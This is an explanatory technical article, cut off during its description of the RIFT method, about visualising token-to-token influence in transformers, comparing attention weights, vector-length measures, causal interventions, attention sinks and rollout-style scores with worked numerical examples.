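# Tracing Reasoning and Knowledge Retrieval in Transformers by Visualising Token-to-Token Influence

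## Attention in a transformer and three meanings of influence

A transformer is the neural network design behind today's large language models. The model takes in a text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text through many layers of arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Researchers visualise that arithmetic to find out which words affected the result, usually by drawing lines between words. A line from "Paris" to "is" means that something about "Paris" affected what the model computed at "is". This drawing is called an influence map, and each line is an edge from a source to a destination.

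People use influence maps to explain how a model recalled a fact or reached a conclusion. But "influence" has at least three meanings in this literature, and the maps look much the same whichever meaning their lines represent. Telling the meanings apart takes some knowledge of what happens inside the model.

### From a prompt to a next token

A model might well continue the prompt "The French speak" with "French". It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In this prompt, each word is one token. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Data visualization empowers", which becomes four tokens because "empowers" splits into "em" and "powers".

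At each token's position in the sequence, the model holds a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. At first this vector encodes only the token and its position. Each layer then adds its output to the vector, and what it adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, call this running total the residual stream.

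Each layer has attention heads, which copy information from one position to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

Only attention heads move information between positions, so anything "French" contributes to the prediction after "speak" must reach the final position through them. This is why most influence maps show attention. For the same reason, the MLP layers get no lines of their own, although they hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, according to Elhage and colleagues. Readers can watch these steps on their own prompts in a tool built by Cho and colleagues, which runs GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, in a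 web browser.

### One attention head, worked through

For every position, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value from the residual stream. All three are short vectors. To decide how much the destination should take from a given source, the head multiplies the destination's query with the source's key, number by number, and adds up the products. A large total means a good match. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, gives the whole operation in one line:

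Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, with one row per position, and d_k is the number of entries in each key. Dividing by √d_k keeps the scores from growing with d_k. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of these exponentials, which gives positive attention weights that add up to 1.

Models that generate text, known as decoders, add a causal mask. It sets the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its weight zero. In the example, "The" can attend only to itself, "French" to "The" and itself, and "speak" to all three. (BERT, a Google model from 2018 on which much of the early work in this field relies, has no such mask, and every position there can attend to every other.)

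As an example with invented numbers, suppose the query at "speak" is (2, 1, 0, 1) and the keys are (2, 0, 1, 0) for "The", (0, 1, 0, 1) for "French" and (0, 0, 2, 0) for "speak". The dot products of the query with these keys are 4, 2 and 0. Each key has four numbers, so the head divides the dot products by √4 = 2 and gets 2, 1 and 0. The softmax turns these into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The head then multiplies each value vector by its weight, adds the results, and passes the sum through an output matrix that maps it back to the size of the residual stream. Passing each value vector through the output matrix first gives the same answer and shows each source's contribution. The table uses that order, with a residual stream of only two numbers.

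| Source | Scaled score | Attention weight | Vector before weighting | Vector moved | Length of vector moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 2 | 0.67 | (0.1, 0) | (0.07, 0) | 0.07 |
| French | 1 | 0.24 | (3, 4) | (0.73, 0.98) | 1.22 |
| speak | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.09) | 0.09 |

The moved vectors sum to (0.80, 1.07), and this is what the head adds to the residual stream at "speak".

Separate matrices produce the scores and the vectors. Elhage and colleagues point out that the query and key matrices always act as a product, and so do the value and output matrices. They call the query-key product the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, and the output-value product the OV circuit, which determines what it copies from there. If a model made only of attention heads is run once to record its attention weights, then run again with those weights frozen, its output is a linear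 function of the input tokens.

The split between the QK and OV circuits affects a model's predictions. In the one-layer models that Elhage and colleagues analysed, a single head that makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at" must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. They often found such errors, which occur because the QK circuit matches "keep" with "in" or "at", the OV circuit maps "keep" to "mind" and "bay", and neither circuit involves all three words.

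### A position is not its token

Influence maps label their lines with tokens, but attention heads operate on vectors, and after the first layer the vector at one token's position can also contain information from other tokens. In the prompt "In Texas, Paris is", first-layer heads can copy information from "Texas" into the position of "Paris". If a head in the tenth layer then puts most of its weight on that position, the map will show a thick line from "Paris". The head may be retrieving the city's name, the fact that this is the Paris in Texas, or only "Texas", and the weight doesn't distinguish these.

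In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) list many well-known papers that treat attention between vectors as if it were attention between words. They also object to scores that add up the attention to one position over several layers, since that position may hold a different mixture of information from the input words in each layer.

Mixing affects where a head attends as well as what it copies. Elhage and colleagues describe induction heads, which continue a sequence that has occurred before. If a text contains "Marie Curie" and later "Marie", an induction head at the second "Marie" attends to "Curie" and raises the probability that "Curie" comes next. It can find "Curie" because a head in an earlier layer has stored at that position the information that the previous token was "Marie". A map of the induction head alone shows a line from "Curie" but none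 from the first "Marie", although the match depends on that token.

In BERT, this mixing is less severe than it might be. Brunner and colleagues ran 408 short passages through the model, trained a function to map each internal vector back to an input vector, and checked whether the nearest input in the passage was the right token. To a large degree it was, though less reliably in the later layers. They also estimated how much every input token contributed to each vector. A position's own token contributed a steadily smaller share with depth, but that share usually remained the largest. The estimate uses gradients, which measure the rate at which a vector changes when an input changes slightly. Elhage and colleagues warn that gradients can be close to zero for the kind of contribution that the first "Marie" makes, so the mixing may be greater than the estimate suggests. It is reasonable to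 refer to a position by its token in early layers, but doing so in late layers is a guess.

### What an edge can stand for

The attention weight is the easiest edge to draw. The model already computes it, and it lies between 0 and 1, so it can directly set a line's thickness. In the worked example, the thickest line into "speak" would come from "The", which has a weight of 0.67.

One reason for caution about attention weights is mathematical, since different sets of weights can give a head the same output. In BERT's base version, a value vector has 64 numbers, so in a text of 128 tokens a head mixes 128 vectors into a result with only 64 degrees of freedom. Brunner and colleagues prove that once a text exceeds the size of the value vector by more than one token, there are in general infinitely many sets of weights, all positive and adding up to 1, that give the identical output. The weights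 aren't arbitrary, because the QK circuit still produces one particular set, but two quite different drawings of a head can correspond to the same effect on the rest of the model.

An edge can also stand for the size of the vector that moved. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) write the output of a head as a sum of terms αf(x), where α is the attention weight and f(x) is the source vector after the value and output matrices. They propose drawing the length of αf(x), shown in the last column of the table, instead of α. By that measure, the thick line comes from "French", whose vector is about eighteen times as long as the one from "The". Elhage and colleagues draw a similar measure, value-weighted attention, which uses the length of the value vector before the output matrix.

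The numbers in the table are made up, but the same pattern occurs in a real model. Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT and looked at [SEP], a marker that separates stretches of text and has no meaning of its own. [SEP] received very large attention weights, but the larger the weight, the shorter the vector it multiplied tended to be, so [SEP] contributed little to the output. The rank correlation was −0.69, where −1 would be a perfectly reversed order. For ordinary tokens it was −0.06, or essentially no correlation. A token that receives large weights in this way is called an attention sink, and in decoder models it is usually the first token.

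Length is a better measure than weight, but it still only measures what arrives at a position, and later layers may not use it. Suppose that in the example only the final scores follow the head, and that the score of "French" minus the score of "Dutch" is the first number in the vector. The head contributes 0.80 to that difference. Without the vector from "French" it would contribute 0.07, so this edge matters a great deal. For another pair of candidates, "quickly" and "slowly", suppose the difference between their scores is four times the first number minus three times the second. The vector from "French" then contributes 4 × 0.73 − 3 × 0.98, which is zero up to rounding. Deleting the edge would not change this second difference, although its weight and length are the same in both cases.

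The deletion measures the third meaning of influence, which is the change in the output when someone alters the source or the edge. Only this third meaning is a causal effect. One can calculate it by hand in the example, but in a real model dozens of layers follow, most of them non-linear, so the practical way to measure the effect is to make the change and run the model again. A deliberate change like this to the input or an internal value is called an intervention.

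Interventions differ in what they test. Replacing "French" with "Dutch" in the prompt changes everything that any head reads from that position, including the keys and hence the attention weights. Activation patching, another common technique, replaces an internal value with one from a run on a different text. Attention knockout stops one head from reading one position, which changes a single edge, but other heads can still carry the same information by another route. Researchers can cut that edge in two ways. If they remove the vector from "French" and hold the other weights fixed, the head's contribution to the score for "French" over "Dutch" is 0.07. If they cut the edge before the softmax, its weight shifts to "The" and "speak", and the contribution is 0.09. The gap is trivial here but may be larger elsewhere. A causal effect depends on both the change made and the output measured, so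 a map of causal effects should specify both.

### Faithfulness

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can have either without the other, and they suggest that a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst kind, for instance when a judge relies on it to understand a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They also argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgment, because a person who could judge whether the explanation was correct would not have needed it.

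Influence maps are very prone to this problem. A line from "French" to "speak" looks right to anyone who knows the language, and it would look just as right if the model had relied on something else. A map of weights or vector lengths is accurate as a record of those quantities. It becomes unfaithful when someone presents it as the reason for the output and an intervention doesn't support that claim. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no method will be strictly faithful on every input, since any explanation simplifies, so they propose judging how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs. That seems the right standard for influence maps too, though it is harder to apply than a yes-or-no test.

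A map of attention weights, or of the vectors that moved, can stand in for causal effect only under some conditions. Elhage and colleagues describe one narrow case, a model with only attention heads, each acting in isolation. There, a head's attention pattern can be taken at face value, and its OV circuit gives the effect of each source token on the scores. This no longer holds once heads in one layer supply the queries, keys or values of heads in the next, as happens with induction heads. Every language model in use has many layers of heads with MLP layers between them, so experiments are needed to tell whether such a map reflects causal effect.

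## Reading attention weights directly

The quickest way to make an influence map is to run the model on a text and draw the weights that one attention head computed. Each line then represents only an attention weight, but people often read more into it. In 2019, several groups ran experiments that tested whether this was justified.

### BertViz

BertViz is an open-source tool that draws attention weights for BERT and GPT-2. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) calls the tool's basic display the attention-head view. It shows the text twice, in two columns, with lines running from each token on the left (the destination) to the tokens on the right that the head reads from (the sources). A line's colour identifies the head, and its thickness shows the weight.

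A model has too many heads to inspect one at a time. BERT-Large has 24 layers of 16 heads, which produce 384 attention patterns for every text. BertViz's model view shows these patterns as a grid of thumbnails, with a row for each layer and a column for each head, so a user can spot a promising pattern and enlarge it.

The neuron view shows how a single attention head computes its weights by displaying the query, the keys, their elementwise products, the dot products and the softmax. Vig used it on a GPT-2 head whose weights decrease with distance. The queries were nearly identical at every position except the first, so the words seemed to make little difference, and a few entries in the vectors appeared to account for most of the decrease. Vig suggests that changing those entries could control how fast the weights decrease, but did not test this.

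One of Vig's examples concerns gender bias. Given the prompt "The doctor asked the nurse a question. She", the small version of GPT-2 continued as if "She" were the nurse. With "He" instead, it continued as if "He" were the doctor. Vig then looked at a head whose pattern resembled coreference resolution (working out which noun a pronoun refers to). At "She" this head put a large weight on "nurse", and at "He" it put more weight on "doctor".

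The two continuations are evidence of how the model behaves, but only for a single pair of prompts. The drawing shows only where one head's attention weight fell. Vig chose the head because its pattern looked like coreference, and did not block the edge or alter the head to see whether the continuation changed. Other heads may have been responsible for the continuations. In an earlier paper on the same tool, *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models*, Vig (2019) left the effect of attention on predictions to future work.

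### The 2019 dispute

Other researchers were already testing that effect on older, simpler networks. Most of their classifiers had a recurrent network at the bottom and a single attention layer near the top. A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and updates a vector as it goes. The LSTM is a common type, and a bidirectional LSTM reads the text in both directions. The attention layer gives each position one weight, averages the vectors at all positions using those weights, and passes the average to a final layer that chooses a label. These classifiers therefore have only one set of attention weights to examine, with very little computation after it.

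Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, first tested whether attention weights agree with other measures of a word's importance. These included the gradient of the output with respect to each word and leave-one-out, which measures how much the output changes when a word is deleted. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. For bidirectional LSTMs, the average τ between attention weights and leave-one-out scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.44 across the datasets, and was about 0.3 on IMDb film reviews.

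Leave-one-out intervenes on the input, so this is fairly direct evidence that the weights were a poor guide to causal effect. Jain and Wallace do not treat either measure as the truth, and they concede that a long tail of irrelevant words may lower τ. But gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed much better with each other than either did with attention, though irrelevant words should have added noise to that comparison too.

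They also tested whether different weights would have changed the model's output. For each text, they kept the vectors fixed, shuffled the weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. Then they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the model had put much of its weight on "waste". Shuffling the weights changed the prediction by a median of only 0.006, and the search found weights that favoured "was" and gave practically the same prediction. For many texts, the search found weights whose distance from the originals was close to 0.69, the maximum the measure allows. Recognising diabetes in hospital records was an exception. When the model predicted diabetes, a few words seemed decisive, and moving weight away from them did change the output.

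Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, instead set some of the weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the model's chosen label changed. Their classifiers had five or ten labels. In the main single-weight test, the final attention layer weighted whole sentences, and they compared zeroing the highest weight with zeroing a random one. In 84 to 90 percent of texts, depending on the dataset, neither changed the label. In 8 to 12 percent, zeroing the highest weight changed the label and zeroing the random one did not. The reverse was much rarer, so the highest weight carried some information about importance.

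The attention weights did worse as a full ranking. Serrano and Smith removed items in order of attention weight, highest first, until the label changed, then repeated this with a ranking based on gradients. For every model with an encoder (the part that mixes information between positions before the attention layer), the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did.

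Both papers suggest that a likely cause is the LSTM mixing information across positions. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a network that processes each word separately, the average τ between weights and gradients rose from 0.08–0.47 to 0.48–0.84. When Serrano and Smith took out the encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better, and far fewer removals were needed to change the label. An LSTM can spread the evidence for a label over many positions, so that almost any weighted average of them gives the same answer. A heatmap of the weights over the original words doesn't show this mixing.

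Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had searched separately for each text and detached the weights from the part of the model that computes them, so no actual model had produced the alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter also thought that two labels and a hundred or more weights left so much freedom that alternatives were bound to exist.

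They first tested whether the tasks needed attention at all by forcing the weights to be uniform. This barely reduced performance on two news datasets, so they dropped both as test cases. They also retrained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary between runs. The weights varied a lot for one class of the diabetes task, which makes the alternative weights found there less striking.

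Then they trained an adversary, a second model that learns to match the original's predictions on a whole dataset while keeping its attention weights far from the original's. On all four remaining datasets, they found adversaries with no real loss of accuracy whose weights were on average more than 0.4 from the original's, out of a maximum of 0.69. Pushing the weights further apart usually made the predictions diverge, and by more than the text-by-text search had suggested.

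Their last test used the weights to guide a simpler model that processes each word separately from its neighbours. The table gives the F1 scores, which measure classification accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, uniform weights | Simple model, uniform weights | Simple model, weights from the LSTM | Simple model, weights from an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
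| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST (film review sentences) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights helped the simple model on all four datasets, and the adversary's weights were much worse on three of them. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that trained attention picks up something meaningful about how words relate to labels. That seems right, but a person could mark the useful words in a review without seeing the LSTM, and those marks might help the simple model just as much. So the test does not show that the LSTM relied on the words it weighted. Wiegreffe and Pinter also say that their adversaries are a reason for caution for anyone who wants one faithful interpretation from attention weights.

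Applying these results to a decoder-only transformer involves some guesswork. Serrano and Smith caution that multi-head attention and self-attention may behave differently, so the figures above shouldn't be carried over. The problem of mixing still applies, because every layer of a transformer mixes information across positions again. A decoder also has many heads instead of one attention layer, and does much more computation after most of them, so a single head's weights are a weaker explanation of the output than the weights in these classifiers were.

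On the other hand, a decoder chooses among a whole vocabulary, so it may be harder to change its attention weights substantially without changing the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that shuffling had more effect in question answering over news articles, the most open-ended of Jain and Wallace's tasks. The large vocabulary also affects how to run the test. Serrano and Smith note that in language modelling almost anything might change the top choice, so repeating their experiment would need a graded measure, such as the difference between two tokens' scores.

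### Attention sinks

BertViz often shows thick lines running to the first token in a decoder. Vig saw many GPT-2 heads put all their weight there, a pattern he called null attention, and guessed that it happens when the text doesn't contain whatever the head responds to. First tokens that draw this much attention are called attention sinks, and they can take up most of a map. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 80% of the heads in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B form strong sinks.

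An attention head must always attend to something, because the softmax makes its weights add up to 1. It can still contribute almost nothing by putting its weight on a position whose value vector is very short. Barbero and colleagues examined a first-layer head in Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise, the head attends to the start marker and adds very little to the residual stream. In their example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start marker has the shortest.

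If a sink holds 80% of the weight, a colour scale that runs from zero to the maximum makes every other column of the heatmap look pale, including the ones that matter. Deleting the sink's column and rescaling the rest can be even more misleading. If a head puts 0.98 on the start marker, 0.012 on "French" and 0.008 on "The", the rescaled map shows 0.6 and 0.4. This suggests a clear preference for "French", although the two words together received only 2% of the weight. It is safer to leave the sink in, or to print its share next to the rescaled map.

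Barbero and colleagues argue that training reliably produces sinks because they limit mixing. Every attention layer blends the vectors at different positions, and in a deep model with a long text the vectors could become too alike to be useful. Heads that attend mostly to the sink slow this down. To test the idea, they changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt to Gemma 7B and measured how far the change spread through the model. It spread much further when they removed the start marker. They also predicted that larger models and models trained on longer texts would have stronger sinks, and report that both predictions held.

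At least two good accounts explain how a sink forms, each for a different model. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces the sink in Llama-2-7B to the causal mask. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention never averages its value vector with others, and the result varies more than at later positions. A few neurons in an early MLP layer respond to this by writing huge values into a few entries of the residual stream, which then dominate the match between queries and keys in the next layer. When Li and colleagues stopped a later token from attending to anything before it, that token also became a sink. Exaggerating how far its attention output differed from the average had the same effect, but only increasing the output vector's length did not.

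Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, found a circuit that depends on position. In the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, tokens in the second half of a text gave the first position an average attention weight of 0.563 in layers 4 to 11. Blanking out the first token's identity left this weight almost unchanged at 0.561, but replacing its position signal with that of the second position cut it to 0.017. Part of the effect comes from a constant that GPT-2 adds to every query, and setting that constant to zero lowered the weight to 0.251. Many models have no such constant and still have sinks, so Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism produces all of them.

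Researchers also disagree about whether a sink holds information. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes two readings in the literature, one that treats the sink as a null position for heads with nothing to attend to and another that treats it as a place where the model stores information to retrieve later. *BOS Summary* (2026), which covers models that take both images and text, cites recent work arguing that the sink holds global information that affects what the model generates.

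The storage reading has a problem in a text-only decoder that always begins with the same start marker. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that attention never updates the first token, so the vector at that position is the same for every prompt. It can supply a constant but no information about the text that follows. Sinks at later positions don't have this limit, and a sink on an ordinary first word at least carries that word's identity. It is therefore worth checking what the first token is before dismissing a line to it.

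A sink can also have a large effect on a model's predictions without carrying any content. Xiao and colleagues named the phenomenon while running models with a sliding window that drops old tokens to save memory. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* recounts that the models' predictions collapsed once the first few tokens dropped out, and that keeping four of them restored performance. Without the sink, the softmax has to spread its weight over other tokens, and the heads start moving vectors that they otherwise wouldn't move. An experimenter who cuts the edge from a sink before the softmax may therefore see a large effect and wrongly conclude that the head was retrieving something from the first token.

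Some newer architectures mostly avoid the problem. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, a study led by Alibaba's Qwen team, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiply each head's output by a gate. The model computes the gate's values, which lie between 0 and 1, from the vector at the destination, so a head can contribute almost nothing without needing a sink. The first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8% on average across layers, and from 83% to 4% in one layer. The gated models also predicted text slightly better. Li and colleagues reduced sinks by replacing the softmax with a function whose weights need not add up to 1, and also by rescaling each head's output to a standard size.

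Attention heatmaps from a gated model should look cleaner, but they leave out the gate. A head may show a sharp, sensible pattern over content words and still have almost no effect because its gate is close to zero. When an idle head uses an attention sink instead, it can be recognised from its weights, which concentrate on the sink. A heatmap of a gated model should therefore multiply the weights by the gate or show the gate separately.

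### Weighting by the length of the vector

Kobayashi and colleagues' measure, the length of αf(x), corrects much of this. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.7 on a sink whose transformed value vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.2 on a content word whose vector has length 2. In the raw pattern, the sink's line is three and a half times as thick as the content word's. The measure gives 0.07 for the sink and 0.4 for the content word, so the content word's line becomes nearly six times as thick as the sink's.

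Kobayashi and colleagues worked with BERT and a translation model, but the correction should also help with decoders. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens, even though its residual stream vector is unusually long. Its keys are also short, but they point in nearly the same direction as the queries, which is enough to produce high attention scores.

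Away from sinks, the correction is usually modest. In a typical BERT head, the length of f(x) varies by about 22% around its average. Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.75 between a word's rarity and the length of its f(x), but only 0.06 between rarity and attention weight. BERT seems to reduce the influence of very common words by shortening their vectors, which a map of raw weights cannot show.

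Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the measure on German-to-English translation, where people had marked which words correspond. For each English word, they took the German word with the thickest line as the model's match and counted the errors. Using the best layer, the alignment error rate was 29.8% with raw weights and 25.0% with vector lengths. A standard alignment program, fast_align, scored 28.4%. This is a useful check, but it compares the lines with human judgment, so it measures how plausible they are. A faithful map of a model that translates in an unexpected way would score badly. The result also depended on the set-up. When they matched German words to the English word the model was about to produce, rather than the one it had just read, the layer with the longest vectors had an error rate of 83%, which they did not explain.

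A vector's length doesn't show its direction, as the example with "quickly" and "slowly" showed, or whether later layers use the vector. Vectors can also cancel. If one source contributes (0.4, 0) and another contributes (−0.38, 0), the map shows two thick lines, but the head adds only (0.02, 0) to the residual stream. Vectors from different heads can cancel too, so Kobayashi and colleagues sum the vectors from all heads in a layer before measuring the length. Scores that combine layers, such as attention rollout, start from weights within each layer and don't remove these problems by themselves.

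### What one head's pattern supports

Some patterns are regular enough to suggest what a head does. Vig shows a GPT-2 head in which every word attends to the one before it, and other heads that focus on list items, verbs or acronyms. Vig reports that these other heads behaved similarly on other inputs. Such patterns are reasonable grounds for a hypothesis about where a particular head attends in a particular kind of text. The hypothesis should name the layer and the head, and refer to positions rather than words.

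For Vig's prompts, the hypothesis would be that this head brings information from the position of "nurse" to the position of "She". If so, the head should do something similar with other pronouns and occupations, and the vector it moves from "nurse" should not be negligibly short. A researcher can check both without changing anything inside the model. But to find out whether the head contributes to GPT-2 treating "She" as the nurse, they have to block the edge between those two positions in that head and see whether the continuation changes.

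## Combining many layers into one influence score

A single head's attention pattern covers one step in one layer, but the information behind an answer may pass through dozens of layers before reaching the last position. One score per source token that accounts for every layer is more useful for finding which words in a prompt mattered. The common method is to treat the model as a graph, with a node for each position after each layer, and combine the attention weights along its edges.

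*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two such scores, attention rollout and attention flow. Both are still commonly used, although recent experiments suggest that in decoders they mostly measure how early a token appears in the sequence.

### Rollout and attention flow

Both scores start from the same graph. Abnar and Zuidema average the attention weights over all heads in a layer, then account for the residual stream by setting the strength of each edge to

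c = (attention + identity) / 2

where the identity is 1 for the edge from a position to itself and 0 for every other edge. In effect, each position takes half of its new vector from its old one and half from attention, and the edges into it still add up to 1. The one-half is a convention, not something they measured in a model.

Rollout treats an edge's strength as the share of information that passes along it. It multiplies the edge strengths along each route from a source token to the answer position, then adds up the products. This amounts to multiplying all the layers' matrices together.

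Attention flow treats the strength of each edge as a capacity, like the width of a pipe. A route can carry no more than its narrowest edge allows, and routes that share an edge also share its capacity. The score is the maximum flow, which is the most that all routes together can carry from the source to the answer position. Attention flow is much slower to compute than rollout. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that its computation time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, compared with the square for rollout.

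Here is a small decoder with two layers and three tokens, again with invented numbers. Each row shows how much one position takes from tokens 1, 2 and 3.

| Destination | Attention, layer 1 | Edge strengths, layer 1 | Attention, layer 2 | Edge strengths, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Token 2 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.75, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.75, 0) |
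| Token 3 | (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | (0.05, 0.05, 0.9) |

Two routes lead from token 2 to the last position. Information can stay at token 2 in the first layer and move in the second, which gives 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.0375, or move in the first layer and stay in the second, which gives 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. Rollout adds these products to get 0.3075. In attention flow, the smallest weight on each route limits its flow, to 0.05 on the first and 0.3 on the second. The routes share no edge, so the maximum flow is their sum, 0.35. The same steps for all three tokens give a rollout of (0.1525, 0.3075, 0.54) and a maximum flow of (0.2, 0.35, 0.6).

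In the last layer's raw attention, tokens 1 and 2 both have a weight of 0.1. Both scores are much higher for token 2, because the third position had already taken in a lot from token 2 in the first layer. The scores are meant to account for this mixing, which makes raw weights in late layers hard to read.

Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer encoder to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, given the start of a sentence such as "the key to the cabinets". They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. In the last layer, the average rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for attention flow. When they tested DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on the sentiment of film reviews, they compared the scores with gradients instead, and the correlations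 were only 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14 respectively.

The graph leaves out the MLP layers and what each head copies. An attention sink therefore gets a high score even if its value vector is close to zero, unless the attention weights are first replaced with the lengths of the vectors the heads move.

### Why early tokens score highly in a decoder

Abnar and Zuidema's encoder had no causal mask. They warned that both scores would favour the first tokens in a decoder, and recommended first normalising for how much of the text each position can attend to.

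The bias comes from the number of routes. In a decoder, information can only stay at its position or move to a later one, so a route is a list of positions that never goes backwards. Over L layers, the number of routes from a source at position s to the answer position t is

C(t − s + L − 1, L − 1)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With three layers, there are 3 routes from one token back and 15 from four tokens back. With 28 layers, there are 28 routes from the previous token and about 3 × 10²⁷ from a token 100 positions back. This count goes back to Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, who also show that decoders can lose sensitivity to specific tokens in the input.

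In *RIFT*, a preprint from October 2026, Jin, Dong and Li calculate rollout and attention flow when every edge has the same strength c. Each route through the L layers then contributes c to the power L to rollout, so rollout is proportional to the number of routes. Attention flow grows more slowly with distance, as c(t − s + 1), where s is the source and t is the answer position. This is because t − s + 1 routes move in the first layer to a position from s to t, stay there, and move to t in the last layer. No two of these routes share an edge, and together they use the full capacity of every edge out of the source that can lead to the answer. With three layers, a token four positions back gets five times the rollout and two and a half times the flow of a token one position back, although every edge is equally strong.

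Real edges have unequal weights, and a recent token may have very strong ones. In the worked example, the last token has the highest score on both measures. But repeating the same two layers, with the same attention patterns, changes rollout to (0.37, 0.34, 0.29) at four layers and (0.71, 0.21, 0.09) at eight. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) derives this effect in general. Causal masking shifts attention in deep networks towards earlier positions, and position encodings that favour nearby tokens only partly offset it. If the graph has no residual connections, rollout ends up entirely on the first token as the number of layers grows.

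In a deep model, attention flow can also favour early tokens because their information can reach the answer position through more edges. Everything that reaches this position must arrive through one of its edges in the last layer. Information from source s can use the edges from s and from every later position, so the flow can't exceed the sum of their strengths. When the earlier layers have enough capacity, the flow equals this sum, and Jin and colleagues found that it did so exactly in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. Moving the source one token earlier adds an edge to the sum and removes none, so when the flow equals the sum, the score must rank tokens from earliest to latest whatever the text is about.

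A score can be biased towards early tokens even when the model is not. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) gives the example of a masked model whose value matrix is zero. Its attention moves no information between tokens, so early tokens have no advantage, but a rollout of its attention weights could still rank them highest.

### RIFT

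Jin and colleagues propose RIFT (Resistance-based Information Flow in Transformers), which uses the same graph as rollout but scores each token only by its best route to the answer, however many routes there are. An edge of strength c has a resistance of 1/c, and a route's resistance is the sum over its edges. A token's score is 1 divided by the lowest resistance among its routes to the answer. A single weak edge gives a route high resistance, since an edge of strength 0.01 adds 100 to the total. If all edges are equal, every token gets the same score.

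The algorithm works backwards from the answer. For each position before the last layer, it records the resistance of the edge from there to the answer position. It then moves down one layer. For each position there, it takes each upward edge, adds its resistance to the total recorded at the edge's upper end, and keeps the smallest sum. It repeats this until it reaches the input. In the worked example, the totals before the second layer are 20, 20 and 1.11. The path from token 2 can stay at the second position through the first layer, for a total of 1.33 + 20 = 21.33, or move to the third position, for 3.33 + 1.11 = 4.44. The algorithm keeps 4.44, which gives token 2 a score of 0.225. The scores for the three tokens are (0.09, 0.225, 0.36). Running the two layers twice gives (0.11, 0.14, 0.18), which preserves the order that rollout reversed.

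To test the scores, Jin and colleagues picked 12 source tokens in each prompt and separately replaced each with another of the same kind, such as a letter with an unused letter. In the synthetic tasks, they recorded the change in the logit difference between the right answer and a letter that never appeared as a value. They used the average absolute change over two random replacements as the token's label.

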